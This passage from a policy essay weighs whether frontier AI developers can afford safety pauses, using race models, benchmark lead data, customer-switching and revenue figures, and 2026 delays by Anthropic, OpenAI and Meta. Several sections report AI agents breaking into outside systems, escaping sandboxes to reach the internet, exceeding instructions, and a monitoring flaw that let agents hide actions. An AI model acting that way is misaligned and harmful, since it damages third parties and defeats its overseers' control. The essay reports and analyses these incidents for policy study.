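In most of these models, firms that decide separately go faster or take more risk than they would if they decided together. The exception is Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard case, where the firms would choose to race even as a group. In every model, at least one firm has some room to be more careful. The leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues has room for some safety whenever it is ahead at all, and Gan's restrained laboratory can slow down considerably for a small loss. The models therefore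 give less support to the claim that a firm has no room to act alone than to the claim that acting alone achieves much less than a common rule.

The results depend heavily on the goals the modellers give the firms. Firms seek profit in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the largest expected value at the end in Gan's. Real founders may want other things, such as safety or winning for its own sake. When a firm loses only 1.5 or 2 percent by slowing down, these motives could easily decide whether it does so, especially where founders control the company, as at Anthropic.

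The models also treat each firm as a single decision-maker. They leave out researchers who resign in protest, investors who demand faster releases, and boards that have to take back a chief executive they dismissed, as OpenAI's did. A model can therefore show that a firm could slow down without showing whether anyone inside it could get that decision accepted.

Money matters less in these models than it does for real firms. Development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in Gan's the payoffs come only at the end. Neither includes anything like Anthropic's fixed payments for computing power, so both may overstate how long a real firm could wait. On the other hand, safety improves at the same rate in Fudenberg and Koh's model whatever the firms do, and Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. A firm in either model can't decide to use the time it gains for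 more safety research, but Amodei's main reason for wanting a slowdown is to allow time for that research.

Governments are mostly absent from these models too. Gan's model applies a common rule to all three laboratories, but leaves out how the rule would be passed or enforced and how laboratories abroad would affect it. Nor can a state order a firm to withdraw an AI model, as the American government did with Anthropic's in June, or supply a firm with money and chips because it fears a foreign rival. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors give government the largest role. They consider a publicly funded project that puts safety first, and find that it could make private competitors more cautious.

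## How secure a leader's position is

In the formal models, the size of a firm's lead limits how cautious it can be. Real leads are hard to measure, partly because companies don't release all their AI models. A firm that loses first place may still keep its customers and money, in which case the loss puts little pressure on it.

### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model becomes the leader if it outscores every earlier model on release, and Epoch counts the days until the next leader comes out. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

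Developers stay ahead for longer than seven weeks, which would leave little time for extra testing, because they often replace their own leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over, and the company led for 194 days in a row. GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, overtook GPT-5 in October 2025 by half a point, though each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, but says several leads would be moderately longer if it ignored statistically insignificant increases.

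The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier and that competition has since become much fiercer, with faster but smaller jumps from one leader to the next. The smaller jumps matter when interpreting the seven-week median, since a developer that was never overtaken but improved its own model that often would produce the same figure.

The index also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic may have taken the lead while it was still holding Mythos back, though its rivals may have had unreleased models too.

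Anthropic's history also shows that a developer can do well without the top score. Claude Fable 5 took the lead by one point in June 2026. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic's last model to lead before then was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI overtook in September 2024. During the 21 months when it didn't have the highest-scoring public model, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of American businesses paying for its products, at least among those in the best available data. Much of Anthropic's success came from writing computer code, which is only one of the many abilities the index covers.

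### How far behind the followers are

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run these "open-weight" models without paying the developer. If open-weight models are nearly as good as the leaders' models, the leaders can't charge much extra for theirs.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available, then found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the re-estimates Epoch makes by resampling its test results. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher score, the lag is six months.

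Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight models don't seem to be closing the gap. The true gap may be larger than either estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

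Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so the lag for Chinese models and the lag for open-weight models largely describe the same firms. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the current gap at six and a half months.

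American AI developers' own products help to shorten their lead over Chinese firms. Chinese firms can train on American models' answers, for example, and use methods that American developers have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones so closely.

By another measure, China has almost caught up. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. But a small gap in scores can take a long time to close. GPT-5.5 scores only about 5 percent higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, yet OpenAI released it eight and a half months after GPT-5.

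Lags in months aren't exact either, because models improve in jumps and their scores rarely match. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag depends on whether one compares a follower with the leading model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the leading models. "About half a year" is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

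Even a lead that has lasted for years may not feel secure. David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. If no lead is ever enough, widening the lead won't persuade the American government to slow down.

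### How fast buyers switch

An individual company's nearest rivals are mostly other American firms, and the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI for business customers is the easiest to follow. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, uses data from OpenRouter, a startup that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one service. The article covers some 120,000 companies that use both firms' tools. Anthropic received three-quarters of what these companies spent on the two firms at the start of 2026 and about half in September.

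OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after it launched GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's description of a later Journal chart. Freedom Bunker is a site that reposts market commentary.

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenAI alone handled about 8.6 trillion a day through its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models. That is roughly eight times OpenRouter's entire traffic, and it excludes ChatGPT and everything that Google and Anthropic sold directly. OpenRouter's data also comes largely from AI startups, and its users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so the data probably overstates how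 readily most customers switch.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has broader data. Its index measures what share of its business customers pay each AI company. These customers are mostly American and more interested in technology than most firms, but they include large corporations and many ordinary buyers.

| Period in 2026 | What the figures measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
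|---|---|---|---|
| January | Share of spending on the two, OpenRouter | 75–80% | 20–25% |
| Weeks after GPT-6's launch in September | Same | just over 40% | nearly 60% |
| By early December | Same | mid-60s | mid-30s |
| January | Businesses that pay each company, Ramp | 20% | 36% |
| April | Same | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July update | Same | 42.4% | 39.5% |

Ramp's January figures come from Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026), April's from The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, and July's from *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) in Econ Lab, a newsletter by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian. OpenAI's share rises seven points between April and the July update, although Kharazian calls it flat in the latest month. Ramp may have changed its method, so the ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable than the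 size of the changes.

Ramp's data suggests that buyers often add a supplier without dropping the old one. In January, Anthropic's share rose by three points while OpenAI's fell by only one. According to Econ Lab, only 5.8 percent of businesses that spend on AI use services like OpenRouter. Of these, 93.2 percent also pay Anthropic, 85.8 percent pay OpenAI and 96.4 percent pay at least one, so about 83 percent pay both. A firm with both subscriptions can move most of its work from one to the other in an afternoon, and a count of customers wouldn't show the shift.

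Ramp's spending data does show quick changes. In mid-September its customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December, but by the end of the week Anthropic was narrowly ahead again. First-time buyers shifted even faster. In early December 2025, OpenAI received 60 percent of what they spent on the two companies, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). By mid-March, Anthropic was receiving more than 73 percent of their spending. Kharazian writes that "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months".

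Price explains some of the movement. OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models by 80 percent in the summer of 2026. The head of the software company Retool told the Journal that he had mostly switched to OpenAI and spent about 20 percent less as a result. He also objected to Anthropic's announced plan to keep data from Fable 5's users for 30 days, for what it called trust and safety purposes, because Retool's contracts promised that data would be deleted. Anthropic has since given some customers control over the stored data. The head of another startup, Reevo, wanted to save money and depend less on any one supplier, and said his preference could change again.

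In 2025, Aubakirova and Midha found signs of more lasting loyalty. They wrote that when a new model lets users do something they couldn't do before, users switch to it and don't switch back. That may still be true of some tasks, but OpenAI's gains and losses on OpenRouter in the autumn of 2026 suggest that much of the spending on the two leaders follows the latest release.

Chinese models have gained more in use than in revenue. Park, citing a CNBC investigation, reports that they accounted for at least 30 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week from early February to mid-2026, peaking at 46 percent. But one popular Chinese model cost $0.14 per million input tokens, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If every Chinese token had sold at the lower price and every other token at the higher one, the Chinese firms would have earned only about 2 percent of the revenue at their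 peak share.

### Revenue, cash and commitments

OpenAI's revenue shows what a disappointing release can cost, though the reported figures are easy to misread. In late September, reports put its annualised revenue near $70 billion. Later reports put it at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Freedom Bunker attributes the difference to partners' gross revenue, which the higher figure apparently included, so OpenAI did not lose $20 billion of business.

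Annualised revenue is also a loose measure. OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, according to a Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Other companies may extrapolate from the sales of a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

The Journal's anonymous sources say that OpenAI's sales surged after the popular GPT-6 came out in September, then stalled largely because users were less keen on GPT-6.2. The November figure was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, though revenue held steady. Anthropic's earlier slowdown was milder. Neither episode shows what would happen to a developer that stayed behind for a year.

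OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, about as much as the cash Anthropic reports in its prospectus. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the money would last almost three years without new investment, so OpenAI could survive several weak releases or a long delay.

However, OpenAI has also committed to buying about $750 billion of computing power by the end of 2030. If it pays evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and OpenAI spent all of it on computing, that money and its present balance would total $330 billion, less than half of the commitment. So OpenAI has to increase its revenue, raise more money or renegotiate.

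Raising money has become harder. OpenAI recently reduced both the size and the target valuation of its latest funding round, and Forlini reports that it was still struggling to raise the smaller amount. It may be able to renegotiate with suppliers such as Oracle and Nvidia more easily than expected, because they rely on it as a major customer and wouldn't want it to fail. But if OpenAI needs its suppliers to agree to new terms, it has less control over its own plans.

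Lower prices make the commitments harder to meet. Freedom Bunker estimates from a Ramp chart that the average price of a million OpenAI tokens fell from about $1.00 in July to $0.42 by early December. It also cites Goldman Sachs estimates that a million tokens cost between $0.04 and $0.22 to produce, depending on the chips. On these rough figures, OpenAI still makes money on each token but must sell many more to pay for the same data centres.

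### Why few firms can still compete fiercely

Very few newcomers have benefited from customers' willingness to switch. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and "perhaps Meta and xAI" as the companies able to train frontier models, with DeepSeek as a possible addition. Almost two years later, the American companies on that list are the same. Even counting borderline cases, only xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have come near the frontier since 2023.

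It costs much less to follow the leading AI developers than to lead. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A newcomer would need resources on the leaders' scale to overtake them. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on AI infrastructure will rise from $861 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2028. The most likely new competitors are therefore companies that are already huge. Amazon, for example, released its first open model in December.

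A large income can also help a firm catch up after falling behind. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored almost ten points lower on Epoch's index than o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was less than three points behind the leader. Meta could pay for this recovery with its advertising income, while a company that depends on selling AI might not have had time to do the same.

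High entry costs can limit a market to a few firms, while easy switching makes those firms compete fiercely. Suppose two developers share a market worth $120 billion a year. Each spends $40 billion on training and data centres regardless of its sales, plus 20 cents per dollar of sales to serve customers.

- With half the market each, both make a profit of $8 billion.
- If a tenth of the market moves from one to the other, the winner makes $17.6 billion and the loser loses $1.6 billion.
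- If a third developer enters and each gets a third of the market, all three lose $8 billion.

The market in this example has room for only two firms, but either could quickly become unprofitable if a competitor offered a better model or a lower price. If customers couldn't switch easily, both firms would be much safer and could spend longer on testing. The number of firms is therefore a poor measure of how much freedom they have. According to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, the two companies receive nearly all the revenue of AI startups, but their combined share would be the same whichever of them was ahead.

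The evidence on leads and customers supports part of each view. Few new firms can reach the frontier, as the concentrated-power view holds, but the firms already there can lose first place and much of their customers' spending within months. They are much less likely to drop out of the leading group that quickly, because they have enough money to try again.

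## What slowing down has cost developers

A leading developer can lose first place for a while and recover, so a short delay should not do lasting damage to its position. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each delayed or withheld something over safety while their rivals were free to carry on. The companies chose what to disclose about these decisions, and nobody knows how they would have done if they had gone ahead. The last column of the table therefore shows what happened next, whether or not the delay caused it.

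| Act of restraint in 2026 | How long | Reason | What continued | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from general release | About four months, February to June | Its skill at finding security flaws | Anthropic's own use; access for selected organisations from April | Revenue grew 145% in the second quarter; Amodei says Anthropic lost much of its technical lead |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible hacking ability | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Demand for GPT-6 Astra strained OpenAI's computing power |
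| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks in summer | Followed its models' break-ins at three organisations | Other training | Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, partly because users preferred OpenAI's models |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | No known effect |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Sales of existing models | Revenue stalled |
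| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release dropped | Unauthorised behaviour | Sales of GPT-6; work on GPT-6.2 | OpenAI lost customers' spending to Anthropic |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment; no incident | Smaller-scale research; product releases | Record stock-market listing; shares rose on the day of the announcement |
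| Anthropic waits before using new models for capability research | 14 days per model | To slow AI's improvement of itself | Safety and security research | Too recent to judge |

### A finished model held back

Anthropic's longest delay was with Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, a general release would have let anyone with a credit card use the model to find unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.

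Claude Mythos seems to have had a substantial lead in April. It came first on 17 of 18 benchmarks in Anthropic's own comparison, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). On one difficult set of programming problems it scored 78 percent, against 58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on a set of hard science questions, the three were within two points of one another. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the new model led Epoch AI's index by one point. The April and June scores aren't comparable, but they fit Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which Tech Trenches quotes.

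Amodei made that statement while defending his company's record, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Only Anthropic knows when it could safely have released the model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also cited Anthropic's refusal to serve firms under Chinese control.

Any revenue lost by slowing down is hard to find. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the second quarter, when it was withholding its best model, Mythos, from most customers. Its revenue also overtook OpenAI's that quarter, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had released Mythos to everyone, but only if it had enough computing power to serve the extra customers.

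R&D World doubts that Anthropic sacrificed much by waiting. In early April the company stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with some outside software, saying it had to manage capacity carefully. Its chat service had also been unavailable for roughly 27 hours over the previous 90 days. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it gave up few sales by waiting, though its rivals still gained time to catch up.

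### Pauses after an incident

OpenAI's summer pause affected training as well as release. On 7 August the company said it was slowing work on its upcoming model Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed work on one of its own models for this reason. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on practice tasks.

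After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in parts of its research system where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each affected project to decide whether it could safely resume. A significant number were still on hold on 18 August, as was the largest planned reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run started on 28 August.

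The new precautions used engineers' time and computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also introduced a system that monitors its models during training and tests. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the activity. The system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work needs, so a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for that work would pay about $200 million more. This cost is ongoing, unlike that of a two-week pause. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

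OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. Both can be true because small experiments continued while the largest run waited. The count also doesn't show whether researchers could do the work they most wanted to do.

The pause did no visible harm to sales. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers used GPT-6 Astra so heavily after its September launch that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI's share of spending on OpenRouter also rose to nearly 60 percent. But most of the work on Astra came before the pause. Research time lost in August would affect the models after Astra, so good sales in September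 don't rule out that the pause set OpenAI back.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some of its work that summer. It said in August that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reports, but on 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the situation in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The developers had no such rule, but a developer gives up less by pausing when a close rival is also pausing.

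Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during an outside security test, and that Meta attributed the break-in to a misconfiguration. Meta's advertising income makes a delay easier to afford, so its case is weak evidence about firms that depend on selling AI.

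A few days before OpenAI's second pause, Altman wrote that slowing down would be "well worth this cost" and that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Then a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and it used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

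OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its revenue stalled that autumn, though the Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed the reception of GPT-6.2.

The pause is also too short for delay alone to explain much of the shortfall. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $12 billion below target, and an 11-day delay could open that gap only if annualised revenue were growing by $12 billion every 11 days. The two pauses might have hurt OpenAI indirectly, by making GPT-6.2 a worse model. That would fit the timing, but the reports that attribute the shortfall to the model's reception don't link that reception to either pause.

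Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have cost OpenAI more. OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, KTVU reports. It had planned to release the model to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days before the halt, so OpenAI had to compete against it with an older model until GPT-6.2 was ready. By early December, OpenAI's share on OpenRouter had fallen to the mid-30s. Releasing GPT-6.1 might have kept some customers from leaving, but a model that exceeded its instructions might also have driven businesses away or caused another attack.

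These incidents made it riskier for the developers to carry on as before. After the Hugging Face incident, another attack might have brought OpenAI lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Pausing may then be cheaper than continuing, even for a firm that cares only about profit. So the pauses after incidents are weak evidence that competition leaves firms free to put safety first. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is a mixed case, because OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before a public release but was already under scrutiny for similar behaviour.

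### A delay chosen in advance

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is better evidence that developers can choose their pace. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

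Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", and six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. In a footnote to his essay, he says that smaller-scale work continues and will let Anthropic recover some of the delay, though far from all of it, according to the article *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in the Russian magazine Profile.

Anthropic is also developing AI much faster than it was a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. At double the speed, a new generation of models that would have taken twelve months would take six, or about seven and a half with the six-week delay. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and even at the lower end the delayed generation would take less than eleven months. Anthropic may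 therefore lose ground to its rivals because of the delay but still progress faster than it did before.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors did not punish the company. The shares had sold for $83 in the offering on 19 November and fallen to $73.85 six days later, so large swings were normal. The rise added roughly $260 billion to Anthropic's value, far too much to attribute to an essay about safety.

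Another likely cause was that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Investors had also had a month to learn about the delay, because Anthropic's prospectus disclosed on 26 October that the company had recently postponed pretraining a new model by "more than a month". We can therefore learn almost nothing about the cost of the delay from the share price on 30 November.

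The listing itself is slightly more informative, because Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever even though the company had already disclosed the delay. Investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company, but they may have paid a little less for the shares because of it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a smaller commitment. It sets back such research by at most two weeks per model, and by that much only if researchers could do nothing useful with the previous one. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would have to use an older model about 15 percent of the time.

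Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own wait is shorter. Business Standard attributes the difference to pressure on Anthropic to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. This is plausible, though Amodei describes the shorter wait as an experiment that Anthropic may extend. If competition explains the difference, Anthropic could still wait on its own, but for much less time than Amodei thinks is needed.

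Anthropic and its competitors chose delays they expected to survive, so their survival doesn't show that longer delays would harm them as little. If a company decided that a six-month pause would be ruinous and never tried it, the pause would not appear in the table.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because companies can face legal trouble for misleading statements in a prospectus. It describes safety mainly as a burden that competitors may avoid. Anthropic warns that its precautions could reduce its revenue and slow its progress. According to NDTV Profit, it also warns that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures. Anthropic could then lose revenue and progress while its rivals' models still caused the harm it was trying to prevent.

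Anthropic called overlapping releases of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" in a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The draft also described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as uncertain. The company has to divide its money among this work, computing power and expensive researchers.

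However, in a sample week in July, only about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Doubling that share would cut the computing power for its other research by about 6 percent, from 94 percent of the total to 88. A shortage of good safety projects or researchers might make doubling harder. Still, the prospectus's warnings about cost don't mean that Anthropic is already spending as much on safety as it can afford.

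The prospectus also gives commercial reasons for caution. Anthropic warns that its models might advance faster than its safeguards, which could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. A serious accident at another developer could also hurt Anthropic by turning the public against the industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A firm that releases a dangerous model early may therefore lose more than it gains. Anthropic says it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI, which is the hope behind Amodei's race to the top.

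Prospectuses routinely list many risks, so the warning about revenue doesn't mean Anthropic expects safety to reduce it. Mowshowitz thinks the company understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like a normal business. Anthropic's disclosure that it had delayed pretraining is stronger evidence, since it describes a decision the company had already made.

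### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't see the dates of Anthropic's delay and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in revenue. Opus 5.5 went on sale ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale ten days before the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly coincided with product launches or fundraising, but concedes that this can't prove anyone planned it.

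A developer might also describe a natural break in its work as a pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. The pause would then be real but would set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Siegler lists similar explanations for the August slowdown, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before going public.

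The best reason to believe Anthropic delayed pretraining is that a false claim would be risky. Many employees would know if pretraining had gone ahead, and another reader thinks one of them would report it. Tech Trenches itself believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the prospectus would have legal consequences. The company is also transferring more than 100 employees to safety and security work, which would be an expensive way to support a false claim. This evidence doesn't establish how long the delay is, but an outright invention seems unlikely.

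Continued product releases don't show that the delay is fake. Training for a model released in November began well before then, so a delay to pretraining that month affects products due months later. If the delay is real, customers should see a later or weaker generation of models in 2027, though it will be hard to distinguish the effect of the delay from that of ordinary technical problems.

OpenAI's September pause had similar limits. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did would not have known when to resume. METR and the safety group Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said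 it had fixed all the ones affecting the safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

METR had examined Anthropic too, from August to October, but that review ended before the postponed training run was due to start. The 14-day rule is even harder to check from outside. It exempts safety and security research, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, so someone has to decide whether it is exempt. Amodei wants evaluators inside the company to make such judgments in future. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, went further, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

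### OpenAI makes revenue its main measure

In a memo in early December, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that "time-discounted revenue" would be the company's "north star", or main measure of success. According to Constantin, who draws on a Bloomberg report about the memo, Brockman asked staff to consider how a project would affect revenue before pursuing it. He also asked them to plan six months ahead instead of two years, because two years is "an eternity in AI". He expected investors to examine the company's business more closely once it went public, which it plans to do in 2027.

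Time-discounted revenue counts against delay even if no customer leaves, because it gives a dollar earned later less weight than a dollar earned now. A project that brings in the same revenue three months late loses about 4.5 percent of its value at a discount rate of 20 percent a year, and about 16 percent at 100 percent a year, a rate that might suit a company that considers two years a very long time. These rates are only illustrations, but at any positive rate, a safety team that asked for three more months would have to justify the loss.

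The memo is good evidence of pressure for near-term income, but the reported parts don't suggest that OpenAI will cut its safety work. Brockman was comparing revenue with measures such as weekly users, which don't bring in money by themselves. He also said OpenAI would continue some long-term projects, including drug development, and keep investing in its most advanced models.

The memo went out on the same day that the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's revenue shortfall, but the timing doesn't show that it was a response to the cost of the autumn's pauses. Brockman's stated reason was the planned share sale, and a company with no close rivals would also want good figures before selling shares. The clearest sign of a change would be OpenAI going ahead with a planned release after the model misbehaves in tests shortly beforehand, instead of shelving it as it did with GPT-6.1 in September.

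## Whether the leading firms can bind one another or change the rules

A developer that would lose too much by waiting alone can try to make its rivals wait too, by agreement or through the law. If it succeeds, it has some control over the race. According to Inc. Russia, Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that regulation might let the largest developers shut out competitors, and that an arrangement among the leading laboratories might look like collusion. The developers tried both approaches between September and December.

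### What followed the agreement of 12 September

Amodei published his call for pacing at 10 a.m. on a Saturday, and by 7 p.m. three rival executives had endorsed it in messages quoted by Berkowitz. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details "need working through".

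These messages set no speed and no start date, so nobody could later show that a company had broken its promise. The most specific promise concerned embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Six METR researchers have had this access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research review its security, but that is a smaller step than embedding evaluators. Musk and Hassabis did not mention evaluators in the messages Berkowitz quotes.

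Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic and OpenAI explained their own releases by saying they planned to slow their work, not stop it.

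OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back some of their training that autumn, which gave Google an opportunity to press ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm in Google's position would endorse restraint and then take that opportunity. Google released models in October, but it probably began training them well before 12 September, so their release doesn't show whether it changed its plans after Amodei's essay. Google also had not published a schedule that outsiders could compare with what it did.

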